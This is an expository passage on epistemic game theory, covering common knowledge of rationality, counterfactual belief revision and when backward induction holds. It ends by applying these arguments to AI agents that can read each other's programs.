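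The result does not extend to all games. The centipede game is special because player 1 stays out in all its Nash equilibria. The entry game has an equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, and Ann and Bob's game has one in which Ann goes down at node 1 because Bob would go down at node 2. Common knowledge of material rationality does not rule out either equilibrium. Even in the centipede game, the assumption does not restrict what player 2 plans to do at the middle node, and a credibility test is supposed to assess that plan.

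### Two kinds of "if"

Stalnaker agrees with Aumann that a strategy has to be judged at unreached nodes too, but disagrees about how to judge it there. He thinks that whether a choice is rational depends both on what the player believes now and on how they would revise those beliefs after a surprise.

He illustrates this with two sentences about Shakespeare, which Beckmann discusses. Most people would accept that if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did, since the play exists. But they need not accept that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have. The first sentence is about how we would revise our beliefs if we learned something unexpected, while the second is about what would have happened in different circumstances.

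Suppose Bob knows that Ann will go down at node 1 and that she would go across at node 3 if she got there. The second fact is about Ann's disposition, and it does not settle what Bob would believe if he learned that she had gone across at node 1. He would then know that he had been wrong about half of her strategy, and Stalnaker asks why Bob should go on trusting the other half. According to Stalnaker, Aumann's definition assumes without argument that Bob should.

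### The five-state example

Halpern turned this into a small addition to Aumann's model. He says in his notes that his version is not quite the one in Stalnaker's 1996 paper, but that it is essentially what he thinks Stalnaker had in mind at a round table in 1998. (Aumann stated his theorem during the same discussion, Halpern recalls.)

The addition is a selection function *f*. Given a state *w* and a node *v*, it picks out *f*(*w*, *v*), the state closest to *w* in which play reaches *v*. Halpern imposes three conditions, which he considers reasonable for games in general:

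- **F1.** Play reaches *v* in the state *f*(*w*, *v*).
- **F2.** If play already reaches *v* in *w*, then *f*(*w*, *v*) is *w* itself.
- **F3.** From *v* onwards, everyone's strategies are the same in *f*(*w*, *v*) as in *w*.

Aumann asks whether Bob's move at node 2 is rational given what Bob knows in *w*. Stalnaker, in Halpern's version, asks whether it is rational given what Bob would know in *f*(*w*, node 2), the state where Ann has gone across and Bob has to move. A player is rational in Stalnaker's sense if they pass this test at each of their nodes. Both approaches use Aumann's definitions of knowledge and of rationality at a node.

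The example has five states. The payoff column shows what each player gets.

| State | Ann at node 1 | Bob at node 2 | Ann at node 3 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | down | down | across | 2 |
| *w*2 | across | down | across | 1 |
| *w*3 | across | down | down | 1 |
| *w*4 | across | across | across | 3 |
| *w*5 | across | across | down | 0 |

Ann always knows which state she is in. Bob does too, except that he cannot tell *w*2 from *w*3.

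The actual state is *w*1, in which Ann goes down at node 1. F1 and F3 uniquely determine the selection function. The closest state in which play reaches node 2 is *w*2, because it is the only one in which Ann goes across at node 1 while Bob's move at node 2 and Ann's move at node 3 stay the same. The closest state in which play reaches node 3 is *w*4, because Bob must also go across at node 2 and Ann must still go across at node 3. Pacuit and Roy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives the function's value for every state and node.

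We can now check each node in turn.

- **Ann at node 1.** Play reaches this node in *w*1, so we judge her by what she knows there. She knows that Bob would go down at node 2, which would give her 1. Going down now gives her 2, so she is rational.
- **Bob at node 2.** We judge him in *w*2, where he cannot rule out *w*3. Going down gives him 1. Going across would give him 3 if the state is *w*2, but 0 if it is *w*3, where Ann goes down at node 3. He doesn't know that going across would be better, so he is rational to go down.
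- **Ann at node 3.** We judge her in *w*4, where she goes across and gets 3 rather than 0. She is rational.

Both players are therefore rational in Stalnaker's sense in *w*1. They each know that the state is *w*1, so their rationality is common knowledge. But Ann stops at once and they get 2 each, although backward induction would give them 3 each.

Aumann's theorem still holds in this model. In *w*1 itself, Bob knows that Ann would go across at node 3, so he knows that going across would give him 3. His plan to go down is therefore irrational by Aumann's definition, so the theorem's assumption fails.

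Bob's plan to go down deters Ann from going across, just as the incumbent's plan to fight deters the entrant. Subgame perfection rejects both plans. But Bob would carry out his plan, and doing so would be rational given his beliefs at that point. Fighting would be irrational for the incumbent whatever it believed, because the game ends after it moves. Stalnaker's result therefore applies only to threats whose value to the threatener depends on what someone does afterwards.

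### The condition that restores backward induction

In the example, F3 guarantees that Ann really would go across at node 3, even after her surprising first move. It does not guarantee that Bob would still know this. Halpern therefore considers a fourth condition:

- **F4.** If a player would consider some state *w*′ possible in *f*(*w*, *v*), then in *w* the player already considers possible some state *w*″ in which everyone's strategies from *v* onwards are the same as in *w*′.

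So learning that play has reached *v* cannot give a player new doubts about the rest of the game, though it could remove some. Halpern points out in his notes that the player's beliefs about the rest of the game would stay exactly the same only if F4 also held in the opposite direction, but that backward induction does not need this.

The five-state example violates F4. In *w*1 Bob is certain that Ann would go across at node 3, but in *w*2 he thinks she might go down. To satisfy F4, Bob must be able to tell *w*2 from *w*3. He then knows in *w*2 that going across would give him 3, so going down at node 2 is irrational and *w*1 fails Stalnaker's test. The only state that passes is *w*4, where both players go across throughout.

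Halpern proves that this holds generally. If the selection function satisfies F1 to F4 and no two endings give a player the same payoff, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction. The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose the players know that backward induction would follow after *v*. By F4, the player at *v* would still know this if play got there, so it would be irrational for them to make any move other than the backward induction move. By F3, the player makes the same move at *v* in *f*(*w*, *v*) as in their actual strategy.

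Backward induction thus requires both common knowledge of rationality and an assumption about what the players would learn from a surprise. Clausing (2004) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In his system, true common belief in rationality before the game starts does not lead to backward induction, so he has to add a "forward belief" condition on the players' revised beliefs.

F4 is not a requirement of rational choice, because when Bob violates it, he still chooses well given his beliefs. Whether he should hold those beliefs depends on why Ann went across. The payoffs do not reveal her reason, though her program might if he could read it.

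Stalnaker had instead blamed the partitions in Aumann's model, which imply that whatever players know is true and that they know that they know it. He objected that this leaves no room for surprises or for coherent reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Halpern's version keeps the partitions and still produces Stalnaker's result, so partitions alone do not force backward induction. Beckmann replies that Halpern's selection function lets a theorist work out what Bob would know in *w*2, but does not represent Bob's own reasoning, in *w*1, about how he would change his mind.

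### Samet's hypothetical knowledge

The economist Dov Samet tried to represent that kind of thinking directly in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1993), which starts from a defect in models like Aumann's. Suppose a model has only one state, in which Alice ends the game at once and Bob's strategy is to go down if he gets to move. Bob never moves, so nothing in the model represents him going down, rationally or otherwise, and his strategy is just a label attached to the state, unconnected to anything he does or thinks.

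Artemov (2010), in *To believe, or not to believe*, gives an example of the trouble this can cause. Ann can go down for 2, or go across and let Bob choose between giving her 1 by going down and 3 by going across. Everyone knows that Bob's strategy will be across if she goes across and down if she goes down. Ann goes down. Intuitively this is irrational, since she knows she would get 3 by going across. But Aumann's definition counts her as rational, because it holds Bob's strategy fixed at "down" while varying hers, which makes going across worth only 1.

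Samet's states specify only the moves that the players actually make. He adds an operator for hypothetical knowledge, which represents statements such as "had Alice gone across, I would have known that she was irrational". For each cell of a player's partition and each hypothesis, a rule selects a cell that represents what the player would know if the hypothesis were true. The selected cell must be compatible with the hypothesis, and if the player already considers the hypothesis possible, the rule selects the original cell. A player's strategy consists of what they think they would do at each node. Halpern later showed that selection functions can capture Samet's approach too.

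In this model only actual moves are rational or irrational, and common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. Common knowledge of rationality is compatible with the path of any Nash equilibrium, as long as the players think that the equilibrium strategies would be followed after any departure from that path. Backward induction still does not follow if it is also common knowledge that all the players think they would be rational at their own nodes. Ann may know that Bob thinks he would be rational at node 2, and still think that he wouldn't be if play got there.

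Backward induction does follow from what Samet calls common hypothesis of node rationality. In the three-move game, this means that Ann is rational at node 1, thinks Bob would be rational at node 2, and thinks that Bob, if he were at node 2, would think she would be rational at node 3. Longer games extend this chain of hypotheses. The whole chain is part of what the first player thinks, so the first player's hypotheses determine the entire course of play.

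Samet proves another result that bears on the critics' argument. If common hypothesis of node rationality holds, then at every node off the backward-induction path there is also common hypothesis that, if play got there, not all the players would be rational. In the centipede game, player 1 thinks that going in would be irrational, and that player 2 would recognise this but still expect player 1 to choose rationally at the last node.

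On Samet's account, players who see an irrational move conclude that somebody has been irrational, but they still expect the remaining moves to be rational. Beckmann therefore overstates Samet's condition in thinking it amounts to assuming that nobody ever gives up the belief that rationality is common knowledge. The critics consider it unreasonable to expect rational moves after an irrational one. Samet's theorem does not refute them, because it shows only that the expectation is consistent.

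### Is Stalnaker's example plausible?

Bob's choice to go down at node 2 is hard to believe. Aumann's definition of rationality is so permissive that any doubt about Ann is enough to justify it. If Bob instead maximizes his expected payoff, he needs much more doubt. Going down is worth 1 to him and going across is worth 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that Ann would go down at node 3, so he should go down only if *p* is at least 2/3. This means that after seeing Ann turn down a certain 2, he has to conclude that she would probably choose 0 over 3. It would be more natural to think that she was hoping for 3 and expected him to go across.

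Bob could reject this explanation by arguing that Ann knows he would go down, so she knowingly accepts 1 instead of 2 by going across, and someone who does that may well make another mistake. But this argument is circular, because Ann's move is a mistake only if Bob would go down, and he would go down only because he takes her move as a sign of irrationality. If his policy were to trust her, going across would be rational and his trust would be justified. Both policies are self-consistent, but both players do better if Bob trusts Ann.

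Beckmann accepts Stalnaker's criticism of Aumann's model but questions the example, because he thinks some combinations of beliefs and belief revision policies are too implausible to allow. He proposes to derive backward induction by excluding these combinations, which he regards as a weaker assumption than the ones Stalnaker lists as sufficient.

Despite this objection, common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, because one consistent counterexample, however odd, refutes an implication. But the objection matters for the credibility test. The test would be a good guide in practice if the only exceptions to subgame perfection involved beliefs as strange as Bob's, but in the centipede game player 2 needs to assign a probability of only 1/3 to player 1's continuing at the last node, and a player 1 who did so would lose 1 rather than 3.

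Artemov instead finds the example artificial because it stipulates that everyone knows Ann will go down, Bob would go down and Ann would go across at the end. He also argues that the players do not really have common knowledge of rationality. Knowledge is normally supposed to withstand new information, but Bob's "knowledge" that Ann is rational disappears as soon as she moves unexpectedly, which makes it more like a belief. On this view, Stalnaker proved that common *belief* in rationality does not imply backward induction, and Aumann's theorem about knowledge is unaffected. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), whose author had previously argued against Aumann, also concludes that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge".

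Artemov shows that backward induction follows if the players have what he calls robust knowledge of rationality, which they would not give up even hypothetically. This knowledge has to concern only the remainder of the game. In *w*2 Ann has gone across while knowing that Bob would go down, so her first move was irrational, and nobody can know that everyone has been rational all along, because that is false. Bob must therefore be willing to disregard Ann's mistake when predicting her next move.

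Artemov defends robust knowledge of rationality by listing errors that need not discredit a player, such as random slips, communication errors and faulty implementation. He also describes a game between Holmes and Moriarty that has no stable answer if one irrational move makes Moriarty stop expecting Holmes to be rational. If it is rational for Holmes to go down at the first node, then going across makes Moriarty doubt his rationality and go down to be safe, which makes going across better for Holmes. If it is rational for Holmes to go across, Moriarty still expects him to be rational and goes across too, so Holmes would have done better to go down. Robust knowledge avoids this circularity because Moriarty's expectations do not depend on whether Holmes's first move was rational. Taşdemir, in *On Tolerance Analysis of Games with Belief Revision*, considers unlimited tolerance unrealistic and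 proposes a limit on how many irrational moves a player can make before the others stop expecting rational ones.

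## Three policies for revising beliefs after a surprise

Halpern's F4 and Artemov's robust knowledge both restore backward induction by limiting what a player may conclude from an unexpected move. Other limits are possible, and some lead to different moves. A belief revision policy describes how a player would change its beliefs after observing something unexpected.

The policies below share a minimal account of belief from Battigalli and Siniscalchi's *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2001), in which each player has a separate set of probabilities for every node. Players update by Bayes' rule if what they have just seen had a positive probability. If it had probability zero, they start again with new probabilities, which only have to fit the moves made so far. Each policy adds a restriction on these new probabilities.

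### One surprise, two explanations

Battigalli and Siniscalchi discuss a game from Reny. Player 1 moves at nodes 1 and 3, and player 2 at nodes 2 and 4. At each node the player can stop, which ends the game, or continue.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at node 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at node 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at node 3 | 2 | 1 |
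| Player 2 stops at node 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, player 2 would stop at node 4 to get 3 rather than 0. Player 1 would therefore stop at node 3 (2 rather than 0), player 2 would stop at node 2 (2 rather than 1), and player 1 stops at node 1 (3 rather than 1).

Suppose player 1 continues at node 1 anyway. The move may have been a slip, and player 1 may still reason as player 2 expected. If so, player 1 will stop at node 3, so player 2 should stop now.

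But player 1 may have continued on purpose. Stopping at node 1 would have given player 1 a certain 3, while continuing and then stopping at node 3 gives at most 2, so no belief about player 2 could justify that plan. Continuing twice could give player 1 a payoff of 4, but only if player 2 also continues twice. Player 1 would have to think this at least 2/3 likely, even though player 2 would be choosing 0 over 3 at node 4. If player 1 does believe this, player 1 will continue at node 3, so player 2 should continue at node 2 and stop at node 4 to get 3.

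Player 2 initially believed that player 1 is rational and that player 1 expects player 2 to be rational. Player 1's move is compatible with either belief, but not with both. If the move was a slip, player 2 can still believe that player 1 expects player 2 to be rational, and if it was deliberate, player 2 can still believe that player 1 is rational.

### Strong belief in rationality

A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and at every later node compatible with it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call this a "working hypothesis". A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational will explain a surprising move as rational whenever possible. This use of past moves as evidence of what a player is trying to do is called forward induction.

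A surprise may have several rational explanations, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi rank them by how sophisticated the opponent is under each. A player at the lowest level is rational. A player at the next level also strongly believes that the others are rational, and each higher level adds a strong belief that the others have reached the level below. After a surprise, players attribute to their opponents the highest level that fits what has happened. If every player is rational and reasons this way at all levels, the remaining strategies are those that the economist David Pearce called extensive-form rationalizable in 1984.

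In Reny's game, player 2 starts by attributing the highest level to player 1. If player 1 continues at node 1, player 2 must stop believing that player 1 trusts player 2 to be rational, but can still believe that player 1 is rational. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to continue again, and continues too. A sophisticated player 1 foresees this and takes the 3, because continuing at node 1 would lead to 2 at best.

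Strong belief sometimes agrees with backward induction about unreached nodes. In the three-move centipede game, the rational explanation for going in is that player 1 hopes to exploit player 2, so player 2 stops, as in backward induction.

### Belief in future rationality

Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, describes a policy in which players don't use past moves to predict later ones. At every node, players believe that their opponents will choose rationally now and from then on, that their opponents believe the same about others, and so on. They may believe anything about why earlier moves occurred, so player 2 can treat a surprise as a mistake without expecting another. The policy has much the same effect as Halpern's F4, since a surprise gives players no new reason to change their predictions about the rest of the game.

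In Reny's game, player 2 still expects player 1 to stop at node 3, and so stops at node 2.

Perea compares the two policies using elimination procedures, which show where the policies differ in this game. Player 1's plan to continue and then stop is worse than stopping at once. Belief in future rationality eliminates this plan at node 1, but player 2 can still consider it at node 2, because player 1 has already made the choice that made the plan bad. Strong belief eliminates a plan from the whole game if it is bad at any node, so at node 2 player 2 can only suppose that player 1 plans to continue twice.

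Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, had reached a similar idea in Aumann's framework of knowledge. Their condition, forward knowledge of rationality, requires players to know only about the nodes after their own. They define it backwards from the end of the game. For a player *i* with no successors, the condition *Q*ᵢ is that *i* is rational. For any other player, *Q*ᵢ means that *i* is rational and knows that *Q*ⱼ holds for every player *j* who moves next. The condition for the whole game is that *Q* holds for the first player.

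In the entry game, this means that the entrant is rational and knows that the incumbent is rational. The incumbent need not know anything about the entrant. Balkenborg and Winter prove that this condition implies backward induction. They also prove that, among conditions stated purely in terms of rationality and knowledge, it is the weakest that does so in all games with a given order of moves. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore stronger than necessary for backward induction. They assume that each player moves only once, but do not consider this a serious restriction.

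This result is about knowledge, so it does not explain how player 2 should think after a move that player 2 "knew" would not happen. Perea's version does, because it specifies beliefs at every node.

### Stable belief in dynamic rationality

*Keep "Hoping" for Rationality* (Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, 2009) changes the meaning of "rational" instead. In its model, players rank possible worlds by plausibility and believe whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When play reaches a node, every player discards the worlds in which play does not reach that node.

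Players are dynamically rational if, at the nodes still ahead of them, they do not choose a move they believe is worse than another. Past moves no longer count, so "player 1 is rational" can be false before player 1 makes a mistake and true afterwards. A belief is stable if players keep it whatever they learn as the game proceeds. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper prove that dynamically rational players reach the backward-induction outcome if they have common knowledge that everyone stably believes in dynamic rationality, provided that nobody starts with knowledge that rules out any future move.

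This removes the contradiction in the backward induction paradox, because player 2 can acknowledge that player 1 has just been irrational and still believe that player 1 is dynamically rational.

The critics also objected that a player who has just made one mistake may well make another. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper show that player 2 can consistently dismiss this possibility, but they assume that player 2's belief in player 1's future rationality is stable. In Reny's game, their player 2 stops at node 2, as Perea's does.

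### Equal outcomes, different threats

| Policy | How player 2 sees the move at node 1 | What player 2 expects at node 3 | What player 2 does at node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief in rationality | Player 1 is hoping for 4 | Player 1 continues | Continue |
| Belief in future rationality | Player 1 may have made a mistake | Player 1 stops | Stop |
| Stable belief in dynamic rationality | The move no longer counts | Player 1 stops | Stop |

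All three policies predict that player 1 will stop at once. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that strong belief leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information where no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. Perea notes that belief in future rationality goes further and leads to the backward-induction strategies, including the moves at nodes that play never reaches. Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that both policies yield the backward-induction outcome even if some players move more than once.

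But credibility depends on the off-path moves, where the policies differ. Suppose player 2 warns player 1, "If you continue, I will stop immediately and you will get only 1." Under belief in future rationality, player 1 should believe this, because stopping would be player 2's best move. Under strong belief, the threat is not credible, because player 2 would expect to get 3 by continuing and only 2 by stopping.

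Suppose player 2 says, "If you continue, I will continue too, and then stop at node 4." This threat is credible under strong belief but not under belief in future rationality. Either threat would keep player 1 from continuing, so an observer could not tell which one player 1 believed.

Only the threat to stop immediately belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The other threat belongs to a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect, yet it passes the informal test of credibility because carrying it out would be player 2's best move given what player 2 would then believe. The formal and informal tests agree only if player 2 has the right policy for revising beliefs after a surprise.

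The policies can also lead to different outcomes when players move simultaneously. Backward induction in the strict sense does not apply to such games, although many equilibrium concepts appeal to its logic, as Penta (2024) observes in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game in which player 1 can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or go in. If player 1 goes in, both players choose between X and Y without seeing each other's choice. Players 1 and 2 get 3 and 1 respectively if both choose X, 1 and 3 if both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ.

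In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 stays out because both players would choose Y if player 1 went in. Player 2's threat to choose Y is credible by the subgame-perfect standard, because Y is the best response to Y. But going in and choosing Y gives player 1 at most 1, less than the 2 from staying out. Under strong belief, player 2 therefore has to conclude that a player 1 who goes in will choose X. Player 2 then chooses X as well, so the threat is no longer credible, and player 1 goes in and gets 3.

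Under belief in future rationality, player 2 may think that player 1 went in by mistake and is now about to choose Y. Choosing Y is better for player 2 if the chance that player 1 chooses Y is above 1/4. The policy allows player 2 to carry out the threat but does not require it, so player 1 may rationally stay out or go in.

Strong belief also depends on which explanations player 2 is willing to consider. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a version of this game in which both players take it for granted that a rational player 1 would never go in. If player 1 goes in anyway, player 2 has no rational explanation for the move and may choose Y. The threat is then credible again, although player 2 still strongly believes in player 1's rationality. To prevent this, Battigalli and Siniscalchi include every possible system of beliefs in their model. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli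 and Friedenberg, 2012) characterises what players may do when the model leaves some beliefs out.

### Belief in rationality only at the start

Players could also begin with common certainty of rationality, where certainty means assigning probability 1. After a surprise, they may adopt any belief that fits the moves so far. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, worked out what this allows.

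His example is a centipede game with four moves. Player 1 gets 0 by stopping at node 1. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are (−1, 2) if player 2 stops at node 2, (3, 1) if player 1 stops at node 3, (2, 4) if player 2 stops at node 4, and (5, 3) if nobody stops. By backward induction, player 1 stops at node 1.

Suppose instead that player 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that player 2 would stop at node 2 and a 30% chance that player 2 would continue. Continuing and then stopping at node 3 is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2 to player 1, so player 1 continues. Player 2 was certain that player 1 would stop, and now concludes that player 1 is irrational and equally likely to stop or continue at node 3. Continuing is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 to player 2, more than the 2 from stopping, so player 2 continues. Player 1 then stops at node 3 and gets 3. Both players acted rationally throughout,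 and there was common certainty of their rationality at the start.

Ben-Porath lists other conclusions player 2 could have drawn. Player 1 might be rational but think player 2 acts at random, in which case player 2 should again continue. Or player 1 might be rational and believe player 2 is too, but hope player 2 will mistake the move for irrationality. This last explanation describes the actual player 1, and it is the only one of the three that would make player 2 stop. Under strong belief, player 2 would also have to choose it, because it attributes the most sophistication to player 1.

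Ben-Porath also gives a procedure for finding every outcome consistent with initial common certainty of rationality in games where all payoffs differ. The procedure first deletes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It then repeatedly deletes strategies that are always worse than an alternative, given the strategies that remain, until no more can be deleted. Under initial common certainty of rationality, the four-move centipede can end at node 1, 2 or 3, but not later. Ben-Porath notes, both in this paper and in the published version, *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games* (1997), that an incumbent in Selten's chain-store game may fight. Unlike the reputation models of 1982, this result does not require the entrants to start with any doubt about the incumbent.

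Asheim (1999) remarks that Aumann and Ben-Porath reach opposite conclusions in different models. Aumann assumes common knowledge that the players are rational at every node, whereas Ben-Porath assumes common certainty of rationality only at the start of the game.

Ben-Porath then adds two assumptions, which are also commonly certain. All players give positive probability to the strategies and beliefs that the others actually have, and everyone knows which possibilities the others have not ruled out. The players then reach the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but it need not be subgame perfect. In one of his examples, player 1 keeps to a path that backward induction rejects, because player 2 would take any departure as a sign of irrationality and respond accordingly. So a threat that fails Selten's test can affect how rational players act even when they are, in the relevant respects, right about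 each other.

The threat in the entry game fails even under this weak assumption. Ben-Porath notes that in a game with only two stages, initial common certainty of rationality always leads to the backward-induction outcome.

### Is any policy rationally required?

Bayes' rule does not determine which policy is right, because the policies apply only after an event that had probability zero. Justifying any of them requires more than consistency.

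The case for strong belief is that people usually do things for reasons. If player 2 in Reny's game expects player 1 to stop at node 3, player 2 attributes to player 1 a complete plan that no rational player could have. That seems perverse if another plan would make sense of everything player 1 has done.

But the explanation that player 2 adopts instead requires player 1 to have risked a certain 3 on player 2 throwing away 3 at the last node. Under strong belief, player 2 continues to believe that player 1 is rational by attributing poor judgement to player 1, and it isn't obvious that rationality should always take priority. Battigalli and Siniscalchi do not claim that it should. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, and present their results as a way for others to judge whether those assumptions suit a particular situation.

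Strong belief also requires players to agree on the order in which they delete strategies, because Perea shows that its elimination procedure can give different answers for different orders. In Reny's game, if players begin by deleting only player 2's plan to continue twice, player 1's plan to continue twice becomes bad. If they delete that next, player 2 expects player 1 to stop at node 3, and so stops at node 2 after all. To avoid this, everyone must delete every strategy they can in every round. The order doesn't affect the result of the procedure for belief in future rationality.

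Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, raise a more practical problem. If players disagree about which payoffs are possible, a move can be rational for player 1 even though player 2 can find no rational explanation for it. Player 2 may then respond in almost any way, and player 1 may gain by pretending to be a fool. They prove that arbitrarily small disagreements of this kind can add new predictions under forward induction, whereas predictions based on backward induction are robust to them. Their historical example is the battle of Myeongnyang in 1597, where a Korean admiral with 13 ships faced more than 120 Japanese ships in a narrow strait. The Japanese knew he was a skilled commander but did not ask what could have led him to fight there, and their formation was wrecked when the tide turned.

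The example also counts against belief in future rationality, since the Japanese would have done better to look harder for a reason. It illustrates the main objection to the policy, which is that it allows a player to ignore useful evidence. The policy also lets the player keep treating moves as isolated mistakes, however many there have been, which Rabinowicz and other critics found unreasonable.

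Perea also points out that under belief in future rationality, it can matter who moves first even when neither player sees the other's choice, although it should not. Player 2 must expect a rational choice if player 1 has yet to move, but need not think the hidden move was rational if player 1 has already moved. Strong belief gives the same answer in both cases.

One way to defend belief in future rationality is to assume that players sometimes make mistakes. Ben-Porath proves that players choose their backward-induction strategies if they are rational and there is common certainty at the start that every mistake is possible but unlikely. This assumption allows one mistake to make another more likely, but it requires the probability of a further mistake to stay below a small limit at every node, even after several mistakes. That again assumes much of what the critics dispute. Ben-Porath reports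 that he could not find an attractive set of assumptions that leads to backward induction among players who never make mistakes.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, finds it difficult to justify requiring rational choices in subgames that players can reach only by violating that requirement, and proposes a weaker requirement. Ben-Porath similarly thinks that once common certainty of rationality has failed, it is hard to argue that one explanation of the surprise is clearly better than the rest.

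Some policies fall in between. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, require players to expect rational choices in the future and to attribute a limited form of rationality to past ones. In Perea (2004), *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, players who see a surprising move still believe that the opponent is following an optimal strategy, but make the smallest possible change to their beliefs about what the opponent wants. So players can explain every move as rational and still arrive at backward induction.

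The evidence therefore favours no single policy for all players. In Reny's game, if *m* is the probability that player 1 will continue at node 3, continuing at node 2 gives player 2 an expected payoff of 3*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 2*m*, which is better than stopping if *m* is above one half. Suppose player 1 either slipped and will now stop, or is hoping for a blunder and will continue. Player 2 should then continue if such hopes are more common than slips among players like player 1, even if both are extremely rare. Which is more common cannot be inferred from the payoffs, because an error-prone player 1 and an overconfident one can have the same payoffs, even though player 2 would be right to treat them differently.

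## What a surprising move means when the mover's program can be read

A player's program might show whether the player is error-prone or overconfident, which payoffs alone do not show. Suppose Ann and Bob are AI agents playing the three-move game in which they always get the same payoff. Bob has read Ann's program, which specifies that she goes down at node 1 and across at node 3. Ann then goes across at node 1 instead.

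For a similar game without readable programs, Pacuit and Roy offer Bob two explanations: either Ann did not expect him to be rational and to trust her, or she made a mistake. Having read the program, Bob can be more specific. At least one of these must be true:

- Ann's program selected down, but something went wrong before the move took effect, such as a corrupted message. This is an execution error.
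- The program that is running is not the one Bob read.
- Bob read the right program but made a mistake in working out what it would do.

Ann may still have gone across hoping that Bob would too. But if her program moved across for that reason, the move could surprise Bob only if he had read a different program or misunderstood hers.

### Reading the program again

In Halpern's five-state example, Bob would go down at node 2 because he cannot tell whether the state is *w*2, where Ann would go across at node 3, or *w*3, where she would go down. If he can read the program that will make her last move, he can tell these states apart, and the counterexample fails.

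The same argument works in other games. Halpern's condition F4 requires that reaching a node gives a player no new doubts about the rest of the game. Suppose that in some state *w*, play does not reach node *v*. In the closest state where it does, *f*(*w*, *v*), each player can read the true programs of everyone who still has to move, so every state that a player then considers possible has the same strategies from *v* onwards as *f*(*w*, *v*). By F3, those are also the strategies in *w*. Players never rule out the actual state, so in *w* each player already considered *w* possible. So *w* is the state that F4 requires, and F4 holds.

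If this is true at every node and no two endings give a player the same payoff, common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. This is an inference from Halpern's theorem, which is about states of knowledge rather than programs. The inference assumes that the programs determine the moves, so it doesn't cover execution errors.

The argument works only if Bob can check the program again at node 2, after the surprising move. If he reads the same complete program he read before the game, his knowledge of the rest of the game does not change. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case of Halpern's in which players' knowledge of the rest of the game stays fixed.

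For opaque players, F4 is an assumption about how they react to surprises, and the critics see no reason to grant it. But Bob can read Ann's program and see what she would do next, which gives him a reason to satisfy F4.

### When the program may have been replaced

Suppose Bob cannot check at node 2 which program Ann is running, and knows that her operator could have replaced the one he read. He was certain that Ann would go across at node 3 only because of the program he read, so he now has to consider *w*3 as well as *w*2. F4 therefore fails, and going down can be rational again. Bob's suspicion that he read the wrong program would explain why he loses confidence in Ann so suddenly, which was hard to explain for human players.

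The replacement need not have been likely in advance. Suppose one game in 1,000 involves an execution error at node 1, and two in 1,000 involve a replacement program that goes across at node 1 and down at node 3. After Ann's surprising move, the chance that Bob faces the replacement is about 2/3, which is the threshold at which he is indifferent between his moves. In the three-move centipede game, the threshold is 1/3, so a replacement program that always continues would be enough even if it were half as common as execution errors.

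Bob may also find a new program when he checks. If it specifies down at node 3, he should go down at node 2, because going across would give him 0. Halpern's theorem does not cover this case. F3 requires the rest of everyone's strategies to stay the same in the closest state where play reaches node 2, but here that state contains a different program. Halpern leaves open what further conditions the choice of closest state should meet. But F3 itself is doubtful when programs can be replaced, because the replacement that explains Ann's first move may also change her last one.

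Even so, Bob is better off than a player who cannot read programs. He can respond to Ann's program directly, so he does not need a policy for guessing what her surprising move reveals about her.

### Selten's trembling hand

An execution error does not change Ann's program. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) represents such errors by separating a player's plan from what the player does. Most earlier models assume that players are right about their own behaviour, so an unexpected move can only mean that the player had a different plan.

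Battigalli and De Vito assume that players plan optimally given their beliefs about the others. They also assume that, whatever has happened so far, each player believes the others will carry out their plans from now on. If all players always believe that these assumptions hold for one another, and they are right, their plans follow backward induction in any game of perfect information without relevant ties in payoffs. No move can contradict the assumptions, because they concern players' plans and beliefs, and a surprising move may be a departure from the mover's plan.

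A player who can read the other's program can partly check these assumptions. Ann's code gives Bob good evidence of her plan, but it does not establish that her future moves will match it.

Selten's trembling-hand perfection, the stricter concept he introduced in 1975, also treats surprising moves as mistakes. *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (Battigalli, 1996) summarises the definition. We first change the game so that players can make any available move by mistake, with a small probability. These "trembles" are independent across nodes. We then find an equilibrium of the changed game, and repeat this as the probabilities of the trembles shrink to zero. The strategies to which these equilibria converge form a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

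Play now reaches every node with positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies and players need no separate policy for revising their beliefs. If Ann slips once in 1,000 times at each node, Bob expects 3 × 0.999 = 2.997 from going across at node 2, so he goes across however surprised he is.

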